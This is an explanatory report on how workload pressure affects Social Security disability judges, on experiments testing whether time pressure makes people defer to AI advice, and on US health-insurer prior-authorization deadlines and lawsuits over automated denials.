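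Posner noted evidence that the judges who decide the most cases also award benefits most often. This fits the union's theory, but the causation could also run the other way. If awards take less time, judges who are inclined to grant claims will decide more cases, whatever the quota.

### Do busy judges grant more or deny more?

A better test compares the same judges' decisions as their workload changes. *Workplace disruptions, judge caseloads, and judge decisions* (Shumway and Wilson, 2022) does this using the retirements of Social Security judges. When a judge retires, the remaining judges issue about 5% more decisions for six months. The study used features of the appeal process to hold the mix of cases fixed, so the results should not simply reflect weaker claims.

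The share of favourable decisions fell by 1%, the opposite of what the union predicted. The change is very small for an individual judge. A judge who normally grants half of all claims, and who decides 525 in a year instead of 500, would make two or three fewer awards among those 525 than at the usual rate. Across all the retirements in the study, however, an estimated 16,600 people lost claims they would have won without the disruption.

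Some of those people may have won later on appeal, and some may not have met the legal test, so the figure is not a count of wrongful denials. Besides adding cases, a retirement takes an experienced colleague out of the office, which might also affect decisions. But the study covers the judges and kind of claim discussed in this section, and the extra work came from an event that had nothing to do with the claimants.

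Engel and Weinshall (2020), in *Manna from Heaven for Judges*, studied the opposite change, a drop in judges' caseloads. In 2012 Israel appointed six senior registrars, officials with judges' powers in small civil cases, to try out evening hearings. The authorities placed them in two of the country's six court districts, chosen for practical reasons such as central buildings and parking. The civil caseload per judge in those districts fell by about 14%. Engel and Weinshall compared small claims from 2011 and 2014, leaving out cases that the registrars decided.

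| Small claims | Lighter caseload, 2011 | Lighter caseload, 2014 | Other districts, 2011 | Other districts, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decided on the merits | 20% | 42% | 21% | 21% |
| Ended in settlement | 38% | 30% | 48% | 49% |
| Judge heard a witness | 55% | 67% | 58% | 56% |
| Average length of ruling, pages | 1.42 | 2.48 | 1.62 | 1.50 |
| Plaintiff won everything | 9% | 26% | 11% | 10% |
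| Share of claimed sum recovered | 32% | 47% | 34% | 36% |

Judges used the extra time to do more work on each case and did not finish cases measurably sooner. The results for merits rulings, length and plaintiffs' success held up in every statistical check, while those for witnesses and settlements were less robust.

The direction of these effects is more believable than their size, which is surprisingly large for a 14% cut in caseload. It is hard to believe that losing one case in seven would alone lead a judge to decide twice as many of the rest on the merits. Something else may have changed in those two districts, and this would be difficult to detect with only six districts in the country. Engel and Weinshall acknowledge that they cannot rule out unobserved causes.

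Both studies suggest that people who bring claims do worse when the judge is busier. The most likely reason is that small-claims plaintiffs and disability claimants, unlike patent applicants, bear the burden of proof, and a hurried judge can easily miss the evidence that would meet it. Judges in GAO discussion groups said that a few sentences in hundreds of pages of medical notes can affect the outcome.

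A denial probably does take longer to write, as the union argued, but decision writers do most of the writing, while judges do most of the searching for evidence. That may be why a heavier caseload leads to slightly more denials. Some judges may still respond as the union feared. GAO cites a 2014 report by House committee staff that blamed the quota for improper decisions by some judges, and Social Security's inspector general had investigated judges with both very high output and very high award rates.

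NBER's *Appellate Judges and the Declining Rate of SSDI Approvals* (2024) reports that the national approval rate on appeal fell from over 70% in 2008 to around 50% in 2014, which does not suggest a surge in awards under the quota. New training and turnover among judges explain about a third of the fall. The rest could have many causes, including changes in the economy and in who applied, so the decline is not evidence that the quota caused denials.

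Caseload pressure also seems to produce thinner reasoning. The Israeli results show this directly, because where judges had more cases, they wrote shorter rulings and made fewer decisions on the merits. In Social Security hearings, part of the problem may lie with the decision writers, who have their own production quota. In 2017 the agency set their minimum at 70% of the national average, and by 2019 it had raised this to 95%. Judges in seven of GAO's groups said they often received drafts with mistakes or missing sections that could take hours to fix, so speeding up the writers had left the judges less time.

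### Software that checks decisions

The agency's best-known use of AI in hearings is Insight, a program that checks draft decisions for about 30 kinds of quality problem. It does not decide claims or recommend particular corrections.

When a staff member runs Insight, it extracts the findings and reasons from the draft. It then retrieves facts about the claimant from the agency's records and compares the two sets of information, using both fixed rules and machine learning. If the draft relies on a regulation for people of a certain age, for example, Insight can check the claimant's date of birth. It lists possible problems for the writer or judge to consider and displays a reminder to treat each alert as a starting point for their own analysis.

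The agency first offered Insight to some appeals staff in early 2017, for voluntary use. It found that the software did not slow them down, and most survey respondents considered the alerts accurate and easy to understand. All appeals staff had the software by the end of 2017, and hearing offices had it by late 2018.

Internal studies linked Insight to better correction of drafts, better detection of errors on appeal and faster processing. Glaze and colleagues, who are enthusiastic about the program, do not give the size of these effects. They also say there has been limited formal evaluation of Insight's effect on accuracy and on how many cases come back for a new decision. People who volunteer to use a checking tool may already be more careful than their colleagues, so the trial's favourable results warrant some caution.

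Insight works from the text of the decision and the agency's structured data, so it can catch a contradiction or a missing finding. But if a judge overlooks an important doctor's note on page 600 and writes a coherent denial, the draft could pass every check. Insight is therefore a poor substitute for time spent reading the file. A judge who took the absence of alerts as proof that the decision was right would be showing automation bias, even though the software had made no recommendation.

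Still, the division of work is sensible because a person decides first and the software checks for errors afterwards, so an error it misses leaves the claimant no worse off than they would have been without it. The same appeals office also used a model to predict which claims were likely to succeed. It moved those claims up the queue but did not show adjudicators the predictions, in case they influenced the outcome. That was wise, because the model overestimated how many claims would succeed.

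A production quota can leave room for quality if managers first find out how long the work takes. The office that developed Insight was also under heavy pressure to produce. It was refused extra staff, so it set numerical targets for its professional staff and used some of the time saved to build its analytical tools. Output rose from 94 cases per staff member in 2009 to 161 in 2017. The office based its targets on two years of records of actual hours, broken down into 12 types of work, whereas the judges' quota had no such basis and treated a 300-page file the same as a 3,000-page one.

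### The hearing queue in 2026

For now, the quota puts less pressure on judges than it did in 2016. The agency reported about 281,000 pending hearings in its budget request for fiscal year 2027, according to Allsup (2026), a company that represents claimants. Officials announced that the average wait for a hearing had fallen by 40% to a record low, the Goldsboro Daily News reported.

That may not last, because the same budget request projected that pending hearings would rise 24%, to 349,000, by the end of September 2026, before falling modestly the following year. One likely cause is that the agency has been deciding initial claims faster, so more people receive a denial, and can ask for a hearing, in the same period. Initial decisions took 40 days less on average in fiscal year 2026 than two years earlier, according to Newsroom America's *Social Security Administration Claims Best Performance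 in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026).

The increase would not by itself recreate the conditions of 2016. If the agency still had the roughly 1,350 judges it had in 2021, 349,000 cases would come to about 260 each, or half a year's work at the lower end of the quota. With fewer judges or support staff, the load would be heavier. ABC News reported complaints about staffing cuts across the agency in *After long waits at the Social Security Administration* (2026). Commissioner Frank Bisignano told Congress in June that the agency's performance was the best in its history, but two lawmakers disputed his account of the service, according to 401(k) Specialist's *Social Security’s Bisignano Reports ‘Record Low’ Wait Times, Yet Lawmakers Say Different*.

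The agency also says that productivity rose by 10% in fiscal year 2025 and 8% in 2026. These figures do not measure whether claimants are getting better decisions, since productivity rises whenever fewer people handle the same number of cases.

Much of the automation the agency publicised in 2026 was for tasks other than judging. Its phone systems, which route calls and recognise speech, handled 40% of calls to the national number. The agency also expanded a network that can deliver a claimant's medical records in "seconds or minutes", as Robles reported in *Social Security expands electronic health record sharing to speed up disability claims* (2026). This could remove a long wait from the early stages of a claim without letting software influence the decision.

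Quicker access to records may not save judges time. One hearing office's chief judge told GAO that files had probably grown because representatives could submit records electronically. If the new network adds more pages, judges will need longer for each case while the queue is growing. The agency said in 2024 that the quota could become relevant again if the workload rose, and it had no plans to recalculate the number first.

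## Experiments on people checking AI advice under time pressure

Several teams have run experiments to test the third link, that time pressure makes reviewers defer to automation, and their results are mixed. The researchers planted errors in the software's answers and varied how long people had to catch them. Benefits offices rarely know which of their software's answers were wrong, so the link is hard to test there.

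### Three experiments with a clock

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) asked people recruited online to prescribe medicines to sick aliens. Each puzzle listed an alien's symptoms and a set of rules for working out the best medicine. The AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. The researchers measured over-reliance as the share of second-best and wrong recommendations that participants followed.

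In the larger of two experiments, 316 people worked on puzzles for 20 minutes. Some saw two timers, one for the whole session and one that recommended 60 seconds per puzzle, while the rest saw none. When the AI's recommendation appeared together with the puzzle, over-reliance was 41% without timers and 59% with them. The average time per puzzle was 76 seconds without timers and 41 seconds with them.

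Although timers made participants defer more to the AI, they hardly reduced accuracy. With half marks for a second-best medicine, participants who had the AI scored 77% without timers and 74% with them. Participants who had timers but no AI scored only 51%, so even a mediocre tool helped people in a hurry a great deal.

The team's other experiment, with 159 people, found no significant increase in over-reliance under time pressure. Each person alternated between five-minute blocks with and without a timer, and those who had been hurried kept working fast after the timer disappeared. That would hide an effect of time pressure by making the timed and untimed blocks more alike. It might also mean that a quiet week in an office does not restore careful checking, though such a short experiment can't establish this.

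Shaw and Nave, in *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, didn't find that time pressure made people more likely to follow wrong advice either. In their second study, 485 people tried to solve seven short problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. On all but one, they could consult a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some problems and a confident wrong answer to others. Of those who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong, 74.6% followed its advice with unlimited time and 72.3% did so with a 30-second limit. The time limit still reduced accuracy on the problems where the chatbot was available, from 51.9% to 38.9%.

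The results probably differ from those of the alien puzzles partly because three-quarters of Shaw and Nave's participants followed wrong advice even without a time limit, which left less room for an increase. They also had to choose to consult the chatbot, which used some of their 30 seconds. The share who followed correct advice fell too, from 80.3% to 67.4%, so some people may have run out of time before entering any answer. A claims system that shows a recommendation next to the file is more like the alien experiment.

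In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology professionals, most with over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The participants first did the task without AI, then repeated it two weeks later with predictions from a real AI system, which was very accurate on about half the images. In each round, half the images came with a 10-second countdown.

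The researchers counted how often people moved from the correct side of a clinically important 25% threshold to the wrong side after seeing a wrong prediction. This happened in 19 of 280 judgements in each condition, with and without the countdown. In those cases, the average estimate was off by 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Participants also gave the AI's prediction more weight under time pressure. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the prediction and 1 means adopting it, the weight was 0.54 with the countdown and 0.48 without it.

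| Experiment | Time limit | Measure | Without time pressure | With time pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swaroop and colleagues, 159 people | 60 seconds per puzzle, recommended | Agreement with inferior advice | 51% | 56% |
| Swaroop and colleagues, 316 people | 60 seconds per puzzle, recommended | Agreement with inferior advice | 41% | 59% |
| Shaw and Nave, 485 people | 30 seconds per problem | Wrong advice followed, when consulted | 74.6% | 72.3% |
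| Rosbach and colleagues, 28 people | 10 seconds per image | Correct judgements overturned, as a share of all AI-aided judgements | 7% | 7% |

The 7% is not comparable with the other figures because it is a share of all judgements, including those where the AI was right. With only 19 cases on each side, the study could have missed a moderate difference. As with the alien puzzles, the AI helped overall. Hurried pathologists with AI advice were off by 12.2 points on average, while unaided pathologists with no countdown were off by 13.6. Some of that gain may come from practice, since everyone saw the same images a second time.

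### The answer that comes first

Other research is also divided. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* reports an experiment in which people relied more on facial recognition software when they were under time pressure. But Swaroop and colleagues describe a study by Cao and colleagues in which people gave an answer before seeing the AI's recommendation. When they had less time to reconsider, they usually relied on the AI less.

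These results are consistent with each other if hurried people tend to keep the answer they already have, which is the AI's when its recommendation is on the screen from the start and their own when they have already committed to one. If this is right, a deadline should increase deference to AI mainly in offices where adjudicators see a recommendation before they have read the file. It would matter much less where they decide first and software checks the draft, as Insight does for Social Security judges.

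### Why checking declines

Suppose a tool is right in 95 of every 100 cases, and a reviewer fully checks a fraction f of its recommendations and glances at the rest. If a full check always catches an error and a glance never does, the reviewer catches 5f errors per 100 cases and misses 5(1 − f). For example, a reviewer who fully checks 40% of cases catches two errors and misses three.

Checking always takes time but seldom changes the outcome. If a full check takes 15 minutes and a glance takes two, each full check adds 13 minutes. Only one check in 20 finds an error, so the reviewer spends 260 extra minutes, more than four hours, for each error caught. With a tool that is right 99% of the time, the figure would be almost 22 hours. Checking therefore becomes less rewarding for the reviewer as tools make fewer mistakes.

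A run of correct answers makes the next check seem less necessary. Even a reviewer who fully checks 20 cases in a row has a 36% chance of finding nothing wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced. The experiment apparently had no comparison group without the ten correct suggestions, so it can't separate the effect of that run from the effect of wrong advice.

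Reviewers may accept advice even when they doubt it. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* reports a pilot study, mostly of nurses, in which participants trusted incorrect recommendations less than correct ones but still accepted half of the incorrect ones. The paper suggests that they may have done so because the recommendations looked plausible, saved effort or were hard to verify.

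A deadline adds to this by limiting the minutes available. If a reviewer has m minutes per case, the time for glances and full checks has to satisfy

2 + 13f = m

The office in the earlier example had 20 reviewers and 8,400 minutes of review time a day. With 600 cases a day, reviewers have 14 minutes per case (m) and can fully check 92% of cases (f), so they will miss about two errors a day. With 900 cases, they have 9.3 minutes per case and can fully check only 56%, so they will miss about 20. A 50% increase in caseload therefore leads to more than eight times as many missed errors, even though reviewers trust the tool no more than before.

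The formula assumes that reviewers choose cases to check at random. They will do better if they can tell which recommendations are doubtful, and worse if they save time by skipping the longest files and the tool makes most of its mistakes in those files.

Deferring to the tool may still be the better choice if hurried people make many mistakes on their own. In *The PERFORM Study*, junior doctors in obstetrics and gynaecology answered 73.2% of questions correctly with unlimited time and 49.6% under a time limit. The language models' accuracy fell only from 76.9% to 67.5%. The doctors did not receive AI advice, so the study did not test deference, but it suggests why deferring becomes more tempting, and sometimes more sensible, when time is short. If a rushed examiner working alone would get ten cases in 100 wrong, accepting every recommendation from the tool that is right 95% of the time would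 halve the errors. Whether an office is over-delegating therefore depends on how accurate its staff are in the time they have and how often they overrule the software.

### Requiring a judgement before the advice

The remedy researchers have tested most directly is making people give their own answer before they see the AI's. In Swaroop and colleagues' larger experiment, over-reliance under time pressure was 44% when people answered first, compared with 59% when they saw the AI's recommendation straight away.

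Answering first took 55 seconds per puzzle instead of 41, or 34% longer. If the same were true of claims, a team that could process 900 cases a day would process only about 670. Hurried participants who answered first scored an average of 76% instead of 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The benefit of answering before seeing the AI's recommendation may be concentrated among people who over-rely on it and in difficult cases. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers looked separately at the half of participants who over-relied most. On hard puzzles under time pressure, these people scored 55% when they saw the recommendation first and 70% when they answered first. The other half did about equally well either way. People's tendency to over-rely was also fairly stable during the session, so an office could in principle require a first judgement only from reviewers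 who tend to over-rely, or only in difficult cases. However, difficult cases are harder to identify among real claims than among puzzles designed for an experiment.

A first judgement can even make the work worse if there is too little time for it. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, gave 393 people seven documents about a polluted water supply and asked them to write an essay on whether the city should accept the polluter's offer. Participants had 10 or 30 minutes, with access to a GPT-4o chatbot for the first third of that time, the last third, all of it or none of it. Essays scored higher for valid arguments and references to the documents.

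| Chatbot available | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 |

People who had to start alone and got the chatbot late wrote the worst essays when they had 10 minutes, but did as well as anyone when they had 30. No two 30-minute groups differed significantly, but the overall dependence on time was significant. Among people given 30 minutes, those who had the chatbot throughout remembered less of the documents than those who never had it. This matters for benefit claims because an adjudicator who doesn't know the file can't notice what a summary has left out.

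The chatbot in this experiment was reliable, so the scores measure how well people reasoned and don't measure whether they accepted false advice. They do show that staff need more time per case when a rule requires independent judgement. If an office adds such a rule without adding time, its staff may make a poor first judgement and have no time to improve it.

### Citations, rewards and feedback

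Another approach is to make each check quicker. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, built an assistant for the Los Angeles court that handles debt claims. When a debtor does not respond, court staff must check that the creditor's papers meet a list of legal requirements. The assistant labels each requirement as met or unmet and quotes the relevant passage or table, which the reviewer can open in the original file.

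In a trial with 66 law students reviewing real cases, those who had the assistant were on average 5.3 percentage points more accurate and 26% faster per requirement. They caught most of the assistant's wrong recommendations but followed some. If citations saved as much time in the office with 900 cases, a full check would take about 11 minutes instead of 15, and reviewers would miss about nine errors a day instead of 20.

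Citations helped most when the reviewer had to search many pages for a specific fact, such as the date of the last payment. They helped less with tracing who had owned a debt, which takes more reasoning. Only six cases had an ownership defect, and each group caught half of them. Citations also can't direct the reviewer to a document that the software failed to find.

Shaw and Nave tested motivation in a third study, with 450 people. Half received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. People who consulted the chatbot rejected wrong advice 42% of the time with these payments and feedback, up from 20% without them, but still accepted most of it. They also followed correct advice slightly more often, so they had become better at telling correct advice from wrong advice.

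The study combined payment with feedback, so it can't show which one worked. Feedback would be hard to reproduce in a benefits office, where staff may learn the right answer only after an appeal, or never. Managers could mix in cases whose correct outcome they already know, but someone has to spend time deciding those cases carefully. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) also recommends prompting people to pause and showing them when the AI is uncertain, but none of the three studies tested either measure.

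Telling people that a decision is important may not help, and extra time helps only if they use it to check the AI's advice. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants facing higher stakes took longer to decide but tended to rely more on the AI when it was wrong.

### From the laboratory to an office

A countdown doesn't reproduce the pressure of a caseload well. Rosbach and colleagues point out that time pressure in medicine usually comes from the number of cases. A claims examiner can often save time on an easy case and spend it on a hard one, but a pathologist with a countdown can't do that with images. The examiner also has to keep working for months, while the participants in these experiments worked for an hour or less at a time, except for the law students, whose session lasted four hours.

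The planted errors were also far more common than they would be in a usable claims tool. The AI was wrong or second-best 40% of the time in the alien puzzles, and wrong about half the time in Shaw and Nave's studies. People have a reason to stay alert when errors are frequent, so reviewers using a tool that is right 95% of the time may check less than these participants did. But each recommendation they left unchecked would be much less likely to do harm, because fewer would be wrong. The experiments are better evidence about the direction of the effect than about the number of wrong decisions an office would issue.

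Professionals can be harder to persuade than people recruited online. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, reports that judges often override algorithms. In one study, judges followed a pretrial risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time. But frequent overriding does not mean that judges catch the right errors. In a study of 62 judges, only some did better than the algorithm.

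There is less research on benefits staff. *Due Process on Hold* (2026), a paper about access to food assistance, describes a randomised trial in which chatbots helped caseworkers answer factual questions when the chatbots were accurate. Colorado's trial of AI in unemployment insurance took place without backlog pressure. Neither trial provides much evidence about how deadlines change the way staff check AI advice.

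Conditions in an experiment can be far from those in the office it imitates. In the Los Angeles study, law students had up to 10 minutes per case and a checklist, while the court's attorneys spend about four minutes on average. Worledge and colleagues also examined 92 requests for default judgment that the court had reviewed without the assistant. The court had granted all 92, although six had defects that should have prevented a judgment. By the same definition of a serious defect, students working without AI caught eight of 11 in their trial, and students with AI caught nine. The extra time and the checklist may therefore have mattered more than the software, and the court's own review was already close to nominal without AI.

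## The 72-hour and seven-day rule for health insurers

Many American health plans require prior authorization, which means the insurer will pay for a treatment only if the doctor gets its approval first. Since 1 January 2026, a federal rule has given a large group of these plans 72 hours to decide an urgent request and seven calendar days to decide any other. Some insurers were using software to refuse payment before then, and patients have sued three of the largest over it.

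### Which requests the rule covers

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare and oversees Medicaid, issued the rule in January 2024. The rule's deadlines apply to Medicare Advantage plans (private plans that provide Medicare benefits), Medicaid, and the Children's Health Insurance Program (CHIP). Medicaid and CHIP are covered whether a state runs the coverage itself or pays a private plan to do so. None of the new deadlines applies to drugs. Plans on the federal insurance marketplace keep their old deadlines but must follow other parts of the rule (CMS, 2024). The rule does not cover employer plans or traditional Medicare, where a separate pilot now uses AI to review some requests.

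A law firm's summary, McDermott Will & Emery's *CMS Final Rule Impacts Payers’ Approval and Denial Practices*, compares the old and new limits:

| Type of plan | Urgent, before 2026 | Urgent, now | Standard, before 2026 | Standard, now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | 72 hours | 72 hours | 14 days | 7 days |
| Medicaid and CHIP, private plans | 72 hours | 72 hours | 14 days | 7 days |
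| Medicaid, run by the state | No federal limit | 72 hours | No federal limit | 7 days |
| CHIP, run by the state | No federal limit | 72 hours | 14 days | 7 days |
| Federal marketplace | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days | 15 days |

The limit for standard requests fell by half in most plans, but most plans already had to answer urgent requests within 72 hours. *Insurers must approve care more quickly, but providers seek lasting changes* (Southwick, 2026) therefore overstates the change when it reports that both limits fell by half.

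The time limits include nights, weekends and holidays. The full text of the rule in the Federal Register (2024) gives the example of an urgent request that arrives at 1 a.m. on a Sunday and needs an answer by 1 a.m. on Wednesday. One commenter asked for seven business days instead of seven calendar days, because reviewers work business hours. CMS refused, saying that health care does not follow the business week. An urgent request that arrives at 5 p.m. on a Friday is due at 5 p.m. on Monday, so an office that closes at weekends has one working day to decide it, or none if that Monday is a holiday.

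Both limits are maximums, and a plan must decide sooner if the patient's condition requires it. In Medicare Advantage, the plan has to treat a request as urgent if a doctor says waiting could seriously jeopardise the patient's life, health or recovery. If only the patient asks for a fast decision, the plan judges the urgency itself. Plans can generally take up to 14 more days, raising the seven-day limit to as many as 21 days, if the patient or doctor asks for an extension, or if the plan needs more information and the delay is in the patient's interest.

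The seven-day limit may put little extra pressure on staffing. Seven calendar days usually contain five working days. In the earlier example of an office with a ten-day surge in cases, extending the limit beyond five working days did not reduce the number of staff needed, so cutting the limit from 14 days to seven would not force an insurer with that caseload to hire anyone. But the example assumes that every file is complete when it arrives, and one commenter told CMS that most requests need further information from the doctor.

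A plan that denies a request must now give a specific reason, for example by citing the coverage criteria or explaining that the documents did not support the treatment. CMS wants the doctor to know enough to choose between sending more evidence, trying another treatment and appealing. *Prior Authorization in Medicaid* (Vanneman, 2025), a brief from the advocacy group National Health Law Program, reports that many notices used to say only that a treatment was "not medically necessary". The requirement should make denials easier to contest, but a specific reason does not prove that a person read the file, since software can write one too.

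### When a plan misses the deadline

If a Medicare Advantage plan or a private Medicaid or CHIP plan gives no decision by the deadline, the law generally treats this as a denial that the patient can appeal. In Medicaid programmes that states run themselves, a patient can ask for a hearing if the state fails to act with reasonable promptness.

Several commenters wanted deemed approval instead. Jerry Penso, who led an association of medical groups, made the same demand and called for limits of 48 and 24 hours, according to HFMA's *New regulations are projected to bring providers a measure of relief* (2024). CMS had already rejected the idea when it proposed the rule in 2022, writing that it did not believe it was "practical to require payers to default to an approval". It repeated this in the final rule with little further explanation. It advised doctors to contact the plan and ask why the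 decision was delayed.

That choice is defensible because deemed approval encourages quick denials, which software could issue with little effort. Germany's public health insurers have worked under a deemed-approval rule. The American default removes most of the pressure to deny quickly, because a plan that misses the deadline does not have to pay for the treatment. But it also puts the burden of the insurer's delay on the patient, who must start an appeal after waiting seven days without a decision.

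Regulators can still punish plans that decide late, using each programme's existing powers. For Medicare Advantage, these may include fines and other sanctions for persistent violations. Vanneman considers this enforcement weak, pointing out that auditors had already found poor state oversight of Medicaid plans. If enforcement is weak, a plan with a heavy caseload can simply decide late, so the deadline gives it less reason to automate.

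### Shorter limits for drugs

In April 2026, CMS proposed deadlines for deciding drug requests (CMS, 2026). Marketplace plans would have 24 hours for an urgent request and 72 hours for a standard one. State-run CHIP programmes would have 24 hours for prescription drugs that qualify for federal funding. Depending on the drug, Medicaid and private CHIP plans would have either the 24 hours that already applies to most outpatient drugs or the 72 hours and seven days that apply to other treatments.

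The proposal would also bring marketplace plans under the seven-day limit for treatments other than drugs. These deadlines would start on 1 October 2027. CMS still described the rule as a proposal when it updated its *Prior Authorization API* page on 21 September 2026.

Medicaid already limits the time for drug decisions, and Medicare Advantage plans already have 24 hours to decide urgent requests and 72 hours to decide standard ones for drugs that doctors usually administer. If short deadlines lead insurers to automate, reviews of these drugs should be more automated than reviews of operations and scans at the same companies. A regulator could check this by asking plans what share of each kind of request their software decides.

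### How regulators expected plans to keep up

Before CMS finished the rule, one commenter warned that faster reviews would raise the risk of failed or inferior treatments. Others said that plans would need more staff and might deny more requests if they didn't have enough time. State officials doubted that they could hire people by 2026, since some would first need their legislatures to approve the positions.

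CMS replied that insurers had professional safeguards against mistakes. It conceded that insurers might need more staff but did not require them to hire any. States with special difficulties could ask for temporary flexibility.

The rule requires plans to set up an electronic connection to doctors' record systems, so that a doctor can see which documents a request needs and send them. CMS expected this to bring more complete requests, quicker processing and fewer denials. The connection automates paperwork, which could save reviewers' time without giving software any role in the decision.

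But the connection is not due until 1 January 2027, a year after the deadlines took effect. *Few payers are ready for looming electronic prior authorization deadline* (Heath, 2026) reports that only one in ten insurers and other payers was completely ready for it in the latest industry survey. Throughout 2026, most plans therefore had to meet the shorter limit without the tool that CMS had offered as an answer to the staffing problem. An insurer in that position might turn to faster software for the decisions themselves, though nobody has shown that insurers did so.

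One commenter proposed that algorithms review a large proportion of requests, and another that AI imitate "a consensus of expert human judgment". CMS answered that the rule did not directly address AI, but it encouraged innovation that includes the judgement of medical professionals, along with transparency and continuing checks.

Automation can also lead to shorter deadlines. In 2022 CMS noted that some commenters, including insurers, thought advances in technology made 24-hour answers possible for certain requests. It asked whether better software would allow deadlines shorter than seven days and 72 hours. If regulators shorten a deadline because software can meet it, insurers that still rely on people will find it harder to comply. A later correlation between short deadlines and heavy automation would then not show which came first.

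### Denials at Cigna, UnitedHealth and Humana

In March 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 payment claims over two months of the previous year, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A program called PxDx checked each claim against a list of the tests and procedures Cigna accepted for the patient's diagnosis. If the claim did not match, a doctor could sign the denial as part of a batch without opening the patient's file.

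At that speed, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. At 15 minutes each, they would have taken 75,000 hours, which is more than 200 doctors working full time for the two months. The review was almost entirely nominal. The matching was simple enough to do without AI.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that the program sped up payment for routine, inexpensive tests and that, because the review happened after treatment, no patient lost care. The second point is fair, since these were not prior authorization decisions, but a patient whose insurer refuses to pay may still receive the bill. Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023, and in 2025 a federal judge let part of the case go ahead.

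The UnitedHealth case concerns care that patients were still receiving. The company's software, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will need nursing or rehabilitation after leaving hospital by comparing them with a database of earlier patients. The families of two patients sued, alleging that UnitedHealth used a flawed program to cut off care for older people in Medicare Advantage. Payerchin (2023) reported at the time, in *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients’ health insurance coverage, lawsuit says*, that the class could include thousands of people in 21 states.

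STAT, a medical news outlet, reported that managers set employees a target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the length that nH Predict estimated, which is less than five hours on a 20-day stay. That target leaves employees very little room to disagree with the software, however long they have to study the file. The experiments on time pressure did not test this kind of deference, in which management tells reviewers to follow the software.

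The complaint's best-known figure is a 90% error rate, which the plaintiffs base on the share of appealed denials that patients eventually won. They also say that only about 0.2% of patients appeal, or two of every 1,000 whom UnitedHealth refused. The results of those appeals are weak evidence about the other 998 denials. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the true error rate could be far lower than 90%, though it could still be high.

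UnitedHealth said that nH Predict does not make coverage decisions and is only a guide to the care a patient may need. In February 2025, the judge dismissed most of the claims but allowed the plaintiffs to argue that UnitedHealth had broken its contract. UnitedHealth had said in its own documents that clinical staff or doctors would make the decisions, so the case may depend on whether they did. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the court had ordered UnitedHealth to hand over internal information. That material could show how often employees departed from the tool's estimate, which would be much better evidence of over-delegation than the rate of successful appeals.

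In December 2023, patients filed a separate suit in Kentucky with similar allegations about Humana's use of nH Predict. Humana said it keeps people involved in decisions whenever it uses such tools.

The 2026 limits cannot have caused these practices, which began years earlier. Insurers did face older deadlines, but those do not explain the cases well either. An approval meets a deadline just as well as a denial, so an insurer that only wanted to save time could have automated approvals and left the doubtful cases to its doctors. Insurers also used nH Predict mainly to estimate when a stay should end, which is a different task from clearing a queue of new requests.

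Cost explains more. An insurer saves money when a patient leaves a nursing home sooner, when it refuses a claim, and when it pays fewer doctors to review files. Insurers acknowledge that prior authorization exists largely to limit spending, according to Healthcare Dive. Caseload still matters, since nobody would sign denials in batches if there were only a few a day. But Cigna and UnitedHealth could have reduced the load by hiring more reviewers or questioning fewer claims, and no regulatory deadline prevented them from doing either.

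### Who may refuse a request

California responded with the Physicians Make Decisions Act, which took effect in January 2025. It lets insurers use AI in reviewing requests but forbids the software to "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed doctor, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may do that, and they must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances.

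The act also requires software tools to take account of the patient's own records and bars them from basing a determination solely on data about a group of people. This restriction is plainly relevant to programs like nH Predict. Regulators may inspect the software, and the insurer must review its performance periodically. California's wider rules require a denial sent to a doctor to include the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible for it.

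Those rules would make a 1.2-second denial unlawful, because nobody can consider a medical history in that time. A 90-second denial would be harder to challenge. The act sets no minimum time and does not require insurers to record how long a reviewer had the file open, so an inspector would have to infer from other evidence whether the review was real.

Other states passed similar laws in 2025, but some are stricter than others. Texas barred automated systems from making adverse decisions, even in part. Arizona required a medical director to review each denial personally and use independent judgement. Nebraska barred insurers only from using an algorithm as the sole basis for a denial, and an insurer could arguably comply by having someone quickly sign off on the denial.

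For Medicare Advantage, CMS relies on its general coverage rules, which require a health professional with relevant expertise to review any denial based on medical necessity. In a February 2024 memo, CMS told plans that they could use algorithms to assist with decisions but had to base each decision on the patient's own circumstances. A predicted length of stay alone was therefore not enough to justify ending a patient's care. The memo directly addressed the conduct alleged in the nH Predict suits but did not specify how long a reviewer should spend on a case.

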